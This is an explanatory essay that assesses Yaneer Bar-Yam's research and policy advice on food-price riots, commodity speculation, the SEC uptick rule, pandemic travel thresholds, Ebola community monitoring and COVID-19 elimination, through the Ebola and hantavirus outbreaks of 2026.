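In the summer of 2011, as governments were falling across North Africa, Bar-Yam's group moved from studying where violence happens to studying when it happens. In *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East*, Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011) compared the dates of food riots with the FAO Food Price Index, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's monthly measure of world food prices. When the index peaked in 2008, more than 60 riots broke out in 30 countries. The Arab Spring uprisings came at the next peak, in early 2011. They concluded that riots become likely once the index passes 210.

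They put the probability of so many riots falling above that line by chance at less than one in ten million. This calculation treats the riots as independent, although one riot often encourages another, and the researchers chose the line after seeing when the riots happened. In a more cautious estimate, they counted the whole Arab Spring as one event and put the probability of its coinciding with high prices by chance at just under 6%, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

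They also say they warned of the unrest in advance. On 13 December 2010 they submitted a report to the US government on the effects of the financial crisis. Four days later Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, set himself on fire, which started the uprisings. The evidence for the warning is their own account that the report identified a risk of unrest and political instability from food prices. They do not claim that it named Tunisia or gave a threshold, so it was a timely warning rather than a forecast of the Arab Spring. The link between food prices and unrest was already visible, since Mozambicans had rioted over bread that September.

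Later prices are a better test, although anyone applying it has to convert the threshold first. In 2011 the FAO set the average for 2002–04 at 100, and since 2020 it has used 2014–16. The average for 2011 was about 230 on the old scale and is about 132 on the new one. Dividing 210 by the ratio of the two, 1.74, gives a threshold of roughly 120. (The FAO also changed the mix of foods, so the conversion is approximate.)

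Lagi and colleagues had forecast that even without another peak, the underlying trend would cross the threshold in July 2012, or in 2013 after correcting for inflation. They expected unrest to persist and spread after that. The index averaged a little over 120 in 2012 and about 120 in 2013. Its annual average then fell to about 93 in 2015 and stayed below 100 until 2021. Yet in 2019, with the index around 95, protesters brought down the rulers of Sudan and Algeria and filled the streets of Chile, Lebanon and Iraq. Sudan's protests had started over the local price of bread, which had jumped when the government cut subsidies.

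In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the index reached about 160, higher than in 2008 or 2011. Sri Lankans drove out their president that July, and there were deadly protests over the cost of living in Iran, Peru and Sierra Leone. These events give the idea some support. But the Arab countries had nothing like the uprisings of 2011, and Egypt, the world's largest wheat importer, stayed quiet. The index still averaged above the line in 2023 (about 125) and 2024 (about 122), but there was no continuous wave of food riots.

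The threshold holds up somewhat better when adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 30% between 2011 and 2022, so the equivalent threshold had risen to around 155, and the index was above that for only a few months. This would explain the calm of 2023 and 2024, but the threshold then depends on which prices are used to adjust it. High food prices clearly add to unrest, but a single worldwide threshold has turned out to be a poor guide to when governments are in danger.

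### Who made food expensive?

In *The Food Crises*, Lagi, Bar-Yam and colleagues (2011) attributed the underlying rise in food prices since 2004 to American subsidies for turning corn into ethanol, and the peaks of 2007–08 and 2010–11 to speculators.

They first argued against other explanations for the rise in food prices, and this is the most convincing part of the paper. Many news reports had blamed drought in Australia, but Australia grows under 2% of the world's grain. Others blamed the growing appetite for meat in China and India. Between 2004 and 2010, the two countries' net grain exports fell by 5 million tonnes, while the corn used for American ethanol rose by 95 million, or 67 million after allowing for a by-product that farmers feed to animals.

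The speculators in their model follow trends, buying when prices rise and selling when they fall. Other traders watch supply and demand, and sell when the price is above the equilibrium *P*\*, the level at which the two balance. In its simplest form the model is:

*P*(*t* + 1) − *P*(*t*) = −*a*[*P*(*t*) − *P*\*] + *b*[*P*(*t*) − *P*(*t* − 1)]

Here *P*(*t*) is the price in month *t*, *a* is the pull back towards the equilibrium price *P*\*, and *b* is the strength of trend-following. When *b* is small, the price settles at *P*\*. As *b* approaches 1, the price swings above and below *P*\*, and each swing is only slightly smaller than the last. The full model adds ethanol, which raises *P*\*, and lets investors switch between commodities, shares and bonds. It closely fitted the index from 2004 to early 2011, with bubbles that took about a year to build.

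Many economists doubted that speculators could raise food prices. Someone who buys a futures contract (an agreement to buy grain later at a fixed price) usually sells it before delivery and never takes any grain off the market. Lagi and colleagues responded by interviewing people who set prices at granaries, and were told that they start from the futures price in Chicago. That is a good answer, but it leads to a second objection, which Paul Krugman had made about oil in 2008. If speculation holds a price above equilibrium, people buy less and producers make more, so unsold stocks should grow. Lagi and colleagues replied that stocks respond after six months to a year, and that grain stocks did grow fastest between September 2008 and September 2009. But by then prices had crashed and farmers had brought in a record harvest, so speculation isn't needed to explain the growth in stocks.

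The agricultural economists Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders studied the trading itself for the OECD in 2010 and found no sign that index funds, which bet on commodities in general, had driven prices up. Lagi and colleagues dismissed the study's statistics as invalid and cited other studies that found investment rising before prices did. Their own model can't settle the dispute, because it infers speculators' activity from prices. *UPDATE February 2012 — The Food Crises* (Lagi and Bar-Yam, 2012) estimated the amount of speculative money in the market from how well the model fitted. A close fit shows only that trend-followers could have caused the peaks. Rice is also hard to explain by speculation, because the main index funds didn't hold it, yet its price also shot up in 2008. Lagi and colleagues attributed that rise to India's ban on exports.

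The ethanol argument has held up less well. Food prices and ethanol production had a correlation of 0.98 over 1999–2010, leaving out the 2007–08 peak, but any two series that climb smoothly for a decade will correlate strongly. After 2011 American ethanol production levelled off near its record and later rose a little, while food prices fell by nearly a third and stayed low for years. A bubble lasting about twelve months can't explain so long a divergence. Ethanol may well have raised prices earlier, while farmers were adjusting to the new demand.

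In its February 2012 update, the group tested its unchanged model on new data from March 2011 to January 2012, and the model followed the food price index reasonably well. In *UPDATE July 2012 — The Food Crises* (2012), Bar-Yam and his colleagues warned that a drought in the American Midwest could set off a third bubble. The index rose by about 6% that July, then levelled off and never approached its 2011 peak.

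They advised restoring the old limits on commodity speculation and making less ethanol. Congress let the main ethanol subsidy lapse at the end of 2011, but the law still guaranteed a market for 37% of the American corn crop. The case for using less corn as fuel doesn't depend on the model, because burning corn when food is scarce makes food scarcer.

### The uptick rule

Earlier, in 2008, Bar-Yam had examined short selling and blamed a rule change for a crisis. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. In a "bear raid", short sellers sell so many shares at once that the falling price frightens other holders into selling. From 1938 the SEC's uptick rule made this harder by requiring short sellers to sell above the last price, or at the last price if the most recent change had been upwards. Short sales therefore could not push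 a price down step by step.

In May 2005 the SEC suspended the uptick rule for about a third of the stocks in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, and compared them with the rest. It found little reason to keep the rule and repealed it in July 2007, shortly before the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Harmon and Bar-Yam reanalysed the pilot in *Technical Report on SEC Uptick Repeal Pilot* (2008) and concluded that the SEC had misread the results.

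Over six months, stocks on the New York Stock Exchange returned 9.18% without the rule and 11.56% with it, a gap of 2.38 percentage points. On NASDAQ, which had a similar rule, the gap was 2.09 points. The SEC judged this statistically insignificant. By NECSI's account, the SEC's figures gave a 2.7% chance that the true effect of removing the rule was zero or positive, and the usual standard required 2.5% or less. Pooling the two exchanges lowered that chance to 1.9%. Harmon and Bar-Yam reported three other ways of getting below 2.5%, including dropping seven stocks that had more than doubled.

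They were right that a result this close to the threshold for significance doesn't prove the rule had no effect. But trying several tests and reporting the ones that succeed makes a significant result easier to find, and moving from 2.7% to 1.9% changes the evidence very little. Their next step, extending the gap to 4.8 points a year, was weaker. A gap that large would wipe out over two-thirds of the average return on shares. Removing a restraint on pessimists may well lower prices once, but there is no reason to expect the same fall every six months.

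They also counted stocks that lost over 40% in one day. There were 14 in the year from March 2000, after the dot-com bubble burst, and 32 in the year from September 2007. They took this as a sign of bear raids and wrote that the repeal was a major contributor to the crisis, "if not the outright cause". But banks and lenders were failing in 2008 because of bad mortgages, and their shares would have collapsed under any trading rule. The evidence on sudden reversals was sounder. In the SEC's own data, prices on the New York exchange jumped one way and then back about 20% more often without the rule.

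On 18 November 2008 Bar-Yam made the case for the uptick rule to a wider audience in a *Wall Street Journal* article with Robert Pozen, the chairman of MFS Investment Management. NECSI's press release, *Analysis Shows Uptick Rule Vital to Market Stability* (2008), also called for the rule's return. In July, *It's Time for the SEC to Constrain Abusive Short Selling* (2008), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, had already urged the SEC to consider bringing it back.

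The SEC cited NECSI's 2008 study when it proposed new limits on short selling in April 2009. Bar-Yam and his colleagues presented a further report on 22 February 2010, according to the SEC's memorandum of the meeting, *Proposed Amendments to Regulation SHO* (2010). Using the actual orders for Lehman Brothers shares at one moment in July 2008, they calculated that a burst of short selling would not have lowered the price at all under the old rule. But the price could have fallen 10% before triggering a "circuit breaker", which restricts short selling only after a large fall. They concluded that circuit breakers did not meet the old rule's aims.

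Two days later the SEC adopted a circuit breaker. Once a stock has fallen 10% in a day, short sellers may sell only above the highest current bid. The vote was 3 to 2, and Atwood (2010), in *Divided Commission Adopted Alternative Uptick Rule for Short Sales*, counts more than 4,300 comment letters, so NECSI was one of many commenters. When it explained the new rule, the SEC still held that the pilot and most earlier studies had supported the repeal. It noted that the old rule had generally failed to prevent short selling in steep declines and had restricted it when prices were rising, the opposite of its purpose.

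## What did he advise on epidemics, and how has the advice fared?

Two years before he took up short selling, Bar-Yam published a warning about pandemics, based on his work with Erik Rauch on long-distance travel.

### How travel can make a local disease global

Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006), in *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, simulated hosts and pathogens on a square grid. At each step a healthy host may reproduce into an empty neighbouring square, a sick host may infect a healthy neighbour, and a sick host may die and leave its square empty. Occasionally a mutation makes the pathogen slightly more or less infectious.

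If every host can meet every other, the most infectious strains dominate until they have used up their hosts, and then they usually die out too. On the grid, an aggressive strain kills the hosts around it and runs out of neighbours to infect, while milder strains survive elsewhere. Rauch and Bar-Yam replaced a fraction *p* of the links between neighbours with links to random squares to represent long-distance travel. Below a critical value of *p*, hosts and pathogens still coexisted. Above it, aggressive strains reached fresh hosts before they died out locally, and the system collapsed. Because the change is abrupt, a world that has coped with a lot of travel may be close to the threshold without any sign of it.

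The threshold ranged from one link in 10,000 to nearly half of all links, depending on how fast hosts reproduced and died, and in one setting no amount of travel caused a collapse. The model therefore shows that a threshold can exist but not how close humanity is to it. Bar-Yam conceded this in *Transition to extinction* (2016) and added that the analysis left out how people respond to epidemics. He also wrote there that the whole host population dies above the threshold, but in the 2006 paper the pathogen dies out and the hosts only sometimes do.

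The paper mentions Ebola once, in a list of emerging diseases with SARS and avian flu. NECSI claims on the page for its field office in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) that this research "predicted the likelihood of a virulent Ebola outbreak affecting multiple countries". That overstates the research, since the model has no map and no figures for Ebola. But the general warning was sound, and in 2014 Ebola reached crowded cities in several countries.

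### Acting before the evidence is complete

When a threshold is abrupt and its location is unknown, there is reason for caution before anyone can measure the risk. Bar-Yam argued for such caution more generally in a 2014 working paper, *The Precautionary Principle*, with Nassim Taleb, Joseph Norman, the philosopher Rupert Read and the mathematician Raphael Douady. They confined the principle to risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. Even a small risk of this kind adds up if people keep taking it. If each exposure has a probability *p* of causing ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% after 1,000 exposures and under 1% after 5,000.

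They were especially worried about fat-tailed harm, where one extreme event can do more damage than all earlier events combined. This makes a long record without disaster poor evidence of safety. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the risk, and recommended ordinary risk management for harms that stay local.

Their main example was genetically modified crops. They wanted severe restrictions because the plants can spread beyond the field and a few varieties can come to dominate the food supply. The main objection is that the formula requires a *p* above zero, and the paper doesn't convincingly explain how a modified crop could cause worldwide ruin. Conventional breeders also create new combinations of genes, sometimes with radiation, and their crops spread just as widely. The paper answers that conventional breeding is slow enough for bad results to fail locally, but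 this is less true of modern commercial seed. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from modified crops were less safe than others. No evidence could exclude a rare catastrophe, so if imagining ruin is enough to justify restrictions, almost any new technology can be blocked. The argument applies much better to contagious diseases, because pandemics have already happened.

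### Who ended Liberia's Ebola outbreak?

In January 2014 Bar-Yam presented the travel model at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva and showed a video about the risk of Ebola. Bar-Yam (2016) writes in *How community response stopped Ebola* that his hosts were respectful but, as far as he knows, did nothing about Ebola. Two months after his presentation, the largest Ebola epidemic on record began in West Africa.

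Health workers relied on contact tracing. They asked patients whom they had been near, watched those people for up to three weeks, and isolated any who fell ill. Bar-Yam objected that every new case adds contacts to find, so when cases double, the number of tracers must too. In a city, patients also infect strangers in markets and shared taxis, and cannot name them to tracers. He proposed community-based monitoring instead. Local teams would visit every household in an affected area daily, take temperatures, and isolate anyone with a fever, whether or not they had met a known case. The number of monitors needed would then depend on the number of affected communities rather than the number of sick people. He also wanted limits on travel between communities.

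He took the idea to the head of the UN's Ebola response, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Security Council. In early October he telephoned doctors working in Liberia and learned that neighbourhood teams there had already been going door to door for three weeks, so he had not started the method there.

Wong, Cooney and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Beyond Contact Tracing*, tested it on a simulated grid of 10,000 people, who could infect their four neighbours and, less often, a random stranger. Once monitoring began, a fraction of patients complied, isolating perfectly from the second day of illness, while the rest went on infecting people. In the main runs, 40% compliance was enough to end the outbreak, and 50% matched the fall in Liberia's cases after mid-September 2014.

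A rough formula gives similar thresholds. If each patient would otherwise infect *R*₀ people, monitoring lowers that number to (1 − *κ*)*R*₀, and the outbreak shrinks once it falls below 1. *κ* therefore has to exceed 41% for an *R*₀ of 1.7, as in the main runs, and 50% for an *R*₀ of 2. Wong and colleagues also ran the simulation with an *R*₀ of about 2 and found that 40% was no longer enough but 60% was. Without travel limits, compliance of 20–40% could even prolong the outbreak, because it slowed the spread without stopping it.

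For contact tracing, they used *R*₀(1 − *ρφ*), where *ρ* is roughly the share of infected people whom tracers find and *φ* the share of those whom they isolate successfully. With an *R*₀ of 2, tracers need to succeed about 70% of the time at each step. The 50% compliance needed for monitoring is about as demanding, because monitoring also has two steps. A team must reach the household, and the sick person must then accept isolation. Succeeding 70% of the time at each gives 49% compliance. The advantage of monitoring is that its workforce doesn't have to grow with the number of cases.

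Bar-Yam went further in July 2016, writing, "We know of no other similarly validated explanation for the end of the outbreak." Yet two months earlier Wong and colleagues had conceded that "the direct cause of the reduction is not well documented". The match with Liberia's figures is weak validation, because anything that kept half the patients away from other people early would have produced much the same curve.

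Several other factors could explain the fall in cases. *Modeling Contact Tracing in Outbreaks with Application to Ebola* (2015) credits safe burials, early isolation and changes in people's behaviour as well as community engagement. Tom Frieden, who then ran the CDC, credited local teams that rapidly isolated and treated new cases. Bar-Yam dates both the first door-to-door visits and the turn in cases to mid-September, but people who fell ill that week had caught the virus about a week earlier, so infections had probably started to fall before the visits could have had much effect. Monrovia had begun cremating the dead in August, which prevented some infections at funerals.

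His criticism of contact tracing has better support. The review *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* found that few new cases in Guinea and Sierra Leone came from known contacts. *Contact tracing performance during the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, 2014-2015* (Swanson, Altare and colleagues, 2018) found that tracers in six Liberian counties detected fewer than one in twenty new cases.

*A practical community-based response strategy to interrupt Ebola transmission in Sierra Leone* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial that allows a direct comparison of the two methods. From January to May 2015, local people did both the house visits and the tracing in three communities with about 40,000 residents.

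| How the team found the person | Alerts | Ebola cases |
|---|---|---|
| House-to-house visits | 51 | 1 |
| Contact tracing | 14 | 9 |
| Reports from the community | 6 | 4 |
| Health facilities | 1 | 0 |

House visits produced most of the alerts but identified only one of the 14 cases. Conditions favoured tracing because there were few cases and most chains of infection were known, and Bar-Yam accepts that tracing can work in such conditions. But the trial shows how many false alarms door-to-door screening can produce, and the 2016 simulation did not account for the burden they create.

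### COVID-19

On 26 January 2020, when the WHO had counted about 2,000 cases of the new coronavirus, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb published a short note, *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*. They warned that modern travel would spread the virus faster than past epidemics suggested and that mass infection would overwhelm contact tracers. They urged governments to cut travel and social contact early, because waiting for better evidence could do far more harm. Four days later the WHO declared an international emergency but advised against travel restrictions.

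The note was right about the danger, which few people stated so plainly at the time. The evidence on travel restrictions is mixed. Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Science* that closing off Wuhan reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February, but delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, because infected travellers had already left.

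Bar-Yam soon set up EndCoronavirus.org, a volunteer site that sorted countries into those beating the virus, those nearly there and those that needed to act. In March he called in *USA Today* for an immediate five-week national lockdown. He wanted to eliminate the virus by bringing local transmission to zero and keeping it there, while most Western governments were trying only to slow its spread.

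Five weeks was a reasonable length for a country that started early. If a lockdown halves the number of new cases every five days, the number halves seven times in 35 days and falls to 1/128 of its starting level. New Zealand had about 200 known cases when it locked down on 25 March. It kept the strictest rules for just under five weeks and had no active cases by 8 June. The United States already had about 25,000 confirmed cases by 21 March, and many more undetected. The same reduction would have left hundreds of cases spread across a continent, so five weeks would probably not have been enough without tight control afterwards.

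Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2020) dealt with that problem in *The Impact of Travel and Timing in Eliminating COVID-19*. They counted how many other communities each infected community goes on to infect. That number is proportional to *m*e^(*rT*), where *m* is the rate of travel between communities, *r* is the growth rate of cases and *T* is the delay before a community acts. If the number is below 1, the disease eventually disappears, even if only the infected communities have strict rules. When cases double every three days, waiting nine more days cancels the benefit of cutting travel to one-eighth of its previous rate.

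Elimination worked well for a time in the places that achieved it. Oliu-Barton and colleagues (2021) reported in *The Lancet* that five rich countries they classed as pursuing it, including New Zealand, Australia and South Korea, had about 25 times fewer deaths per head than other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Four of the five are islands and South Korea's only land border is closed, so the comparison overstates the policy's effect. Still, New Zealand and Australia vaccinated most adults before the virus spread widely, which saved many lives.

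Elimination required severe restrictions. Auckland spent 107 days in lockdown in 2021, and New Zealanders abroad had to enter a lottery for a place in quarantine before they could go home. China kept the policy longest and confined most of Shanghai's residents to their homes for about two months in 2022. The value of elimination depended on how governments used the time it gave them. When China abandoned the policy that December, many of its oldest citizens were not fully vaccinated, and most outside estimates put the deaths that followed at over a million.

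The precautionary argument also led to a dispute over forecasting. In March 2020 the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were taking drastic measures based on poor data. He calculated that the virus would kill about 10,000 Americans if 1% of the population caught it and 0.3% of those died. Later that year he, Cripps and Tanner argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 Has Failed* that bad data and assumptions had made predictions unreliable, and that harmful policies had relied on those predictions.

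Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied with *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They agreed that single-number forecasts of pandemic deaths are of little use, but disagreed that this was a reason to hold back from acting. In a simple fat-tailed distribution, the chance that a death toll exceeds *x* falls as *x*^(−*α*). If *α* is 1 or less, the average death toll never settles on a stable value, however many past pandemics the data include. They concluded that governments should prepare for how bad an outbreak could get and act while stopping it is cheap.

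The United States passed the figure of 10,000 deaths within three weeks and reached a million reported deaths in 2022. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had the better argument for January 2020, when nobody knew how deadly the virus was. Their argument weakened as doctors measured the fatality rate, because the tolls of past plagues reveal little about a disease that doctors can study directly. Ioannidis was right that lockdowns do harm, and a precautionary policy has to count that harm too.

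In November 2021, days after scientists reported the Omicron variant, Bar-Yam suggested that it might be eight times as deadly. But in a study of 1.5 million English cases in *The Lancet*, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) found that the risk of death was about 70% lower with Omicron than with the earlier Delta variant. Omicron still killed a great many people because it infected so many. Precaution is a good reason to act before a new variant's severity is known, but it isn't evidence for a particular number, and a false alarm makes people more likely to ignore the next warning.

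### Hantavirus and Ebola in 2026

Bar-Yam now does much of his work on disease through the World Health Network (WHN). Its listed members include doctors, engineers, clean-air campaigners and artists, as well as Leila Hedayatifar, who led the customer study.

On 7 May 2026 he signed the World Health Network's *Open Letter to WHO* about a hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship MV *Hondius*. Hantaviruses usually pass from rodents to people, but the Andes strain on the ship can also pass between people. The WHO had recommended medical masks for people with respiratory symptoms and considered precautions against droplets sufficient. The letter asked for respirators, which filter fine airborne particles, and for airborne precautions in hospitals. By the next day the WHO had replaced "droplet precautions" with "transmission-based precautions during close contact", but the network noticed the change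 only after sending the letter and does not claim credit for it. The WHO still did not recommend respirators.

The WHO thought hantavirus posed little danger to the public. It said the virus rarely spreads between people and is easy to isolate when it does (Semafor, *Hantavirus is ‘not the next COVID,’ WHO says*, 2026). A week later, the WHO was planning studies in more than 20 countries to understand the disease better (Fletcher, *WHO to Coordinate Research on ‘Natural History’ of Hantavirus Transmission*, 2026). Precaution is easy to defend here because respirators for a ship's passengers and their nurses cost very little compared with a lockdown.

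The Ebola outbreak that the DRC declared on 15 May was a far larger emergency. It is caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which there is no approved vaccine. On 24 August the World Health Network (WHN) published a response plan, *Stopping Ebola in the DRC*. The plan appeared in the network's name, so it is unclear how much of it Bar-Yam wrote. It relies on his two 2016 publications on Ebola and repeats their main proposal, which is to make community monitoring the main way of finding cases. Under the plan, contact tracing would be "retained only where it still yields".

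The plan's diagnosis is persuasive. In July the WHO's director-general reported that more than 80% of new cases were people who weren't on any contact list, while tracers were following about 80% of known contacts. Those figures put *ρ* below 0.2 and *φ* at about 0.8 in the formula from the 2016 paper. Their product is at most 0.16, but stopping an outbreak with an *R*₀ of 2 requires 0.5. The plan also addresses the war in the east of the country, because neighbours who check on neighbours don't have to cross front lines or travel with an armed escort.

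WHN's target of more than 40% participation in each community is less well supported. WHN cites the NECSI simulation, but 40% was enough there only under the more favourable of the two sets of assumptions, and compliance meant perfect isolation from the second day of illness. WHN's target would also include people who let a neighbour take their temperature but then refuse to leave home, who would not count as compliant in the simulation.

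The plan also calls for limits on movement inside the country, including quarantine for people before they leave affected provinces. WHN does not want to close international borders. Its best example is Lugbu Chiefdom in Sierra Leone, which ran thirteen checkpoints in the earlier epidemic and stayed free of Ebola while its neighbours did not. The paramount chief fined himself for failing to report his nephew's illness.

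The WHO agrees with much of this and differs mainly over which method should come first. In *The deadliest Ebola outbreak can be stopped* (2026), Ghebreyesus, Janabi and Kaseya, the heads of the WHO, its African region and the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, wrote that communities should help to run the response. They too opposed blanket travel bans and border closures, but they wanted health workers to "track every contact" and asked for every part of the response to grow two- to threefold. WHO Africa's *Communities help drive progress against Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) describes local volunteers and leaders whose work made families more willing to cooperate with contact tracers.

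The case counts since then don't settle the question. The July figures below come from WHN's plan and the August figures from Ghebreyesus and colleagues. The September figures come from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the November figures from Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026), and the latest from WHO's December update.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Deaths | New cases a day since the previous row |
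|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | about 3,200 | about 1,400 | – |
| 21 August | 5,290 | 2,516 | 77 |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 | 86 |
| 24 November | 12,021 | 5,904 | 67 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 66 |

In its plan, WHN described the growth as accelerating and warned that tracers could not keep up with a caseload that keeps doubling. The number of new cases a day has fallen somewhat since early September, even though the official response still relies on tracing, but that response has not stopped the outbreak. Tracers were following 79–84% of known contacts each week, against a target of 95%, and transmission continued in 44 health zones. *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (Herriman, 2026) reports that 25 of the 40 deaths newly recorded on 1 December occurred outside treatment centres, close to the two-thirds that the WHO reported in July. Unrecorded cases could also make the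 trend look better than it is.

Nigeria and Kenya did better with small outbreaks. Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026) reports that both countries had contained theirs and expected to declare them over in December.

If the steady figures are roughly right, each patient in the DRC now infects about one other person, and even a moderate improvement in early detection would make the outbreak shrink. Staffing daily monitoring looks feasible. Congolese health zones average around 200,000 people, so the 44 active zones hold perhaps 9 million. Li and colleagues used 60 visitors for 40,000 people. The same ratio would require about 13,500 visitors in the active zones, and the DRC was already training more than 21,000 community health workers in August. Isolation would be harder to provide. Malaria makes fever common in the region, and WHN accepts that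 most of the people its monitors isolate will not have Ebola. Each would need separate shelter, food and safe care to avoid catching Ebola while waiting to be cleared.
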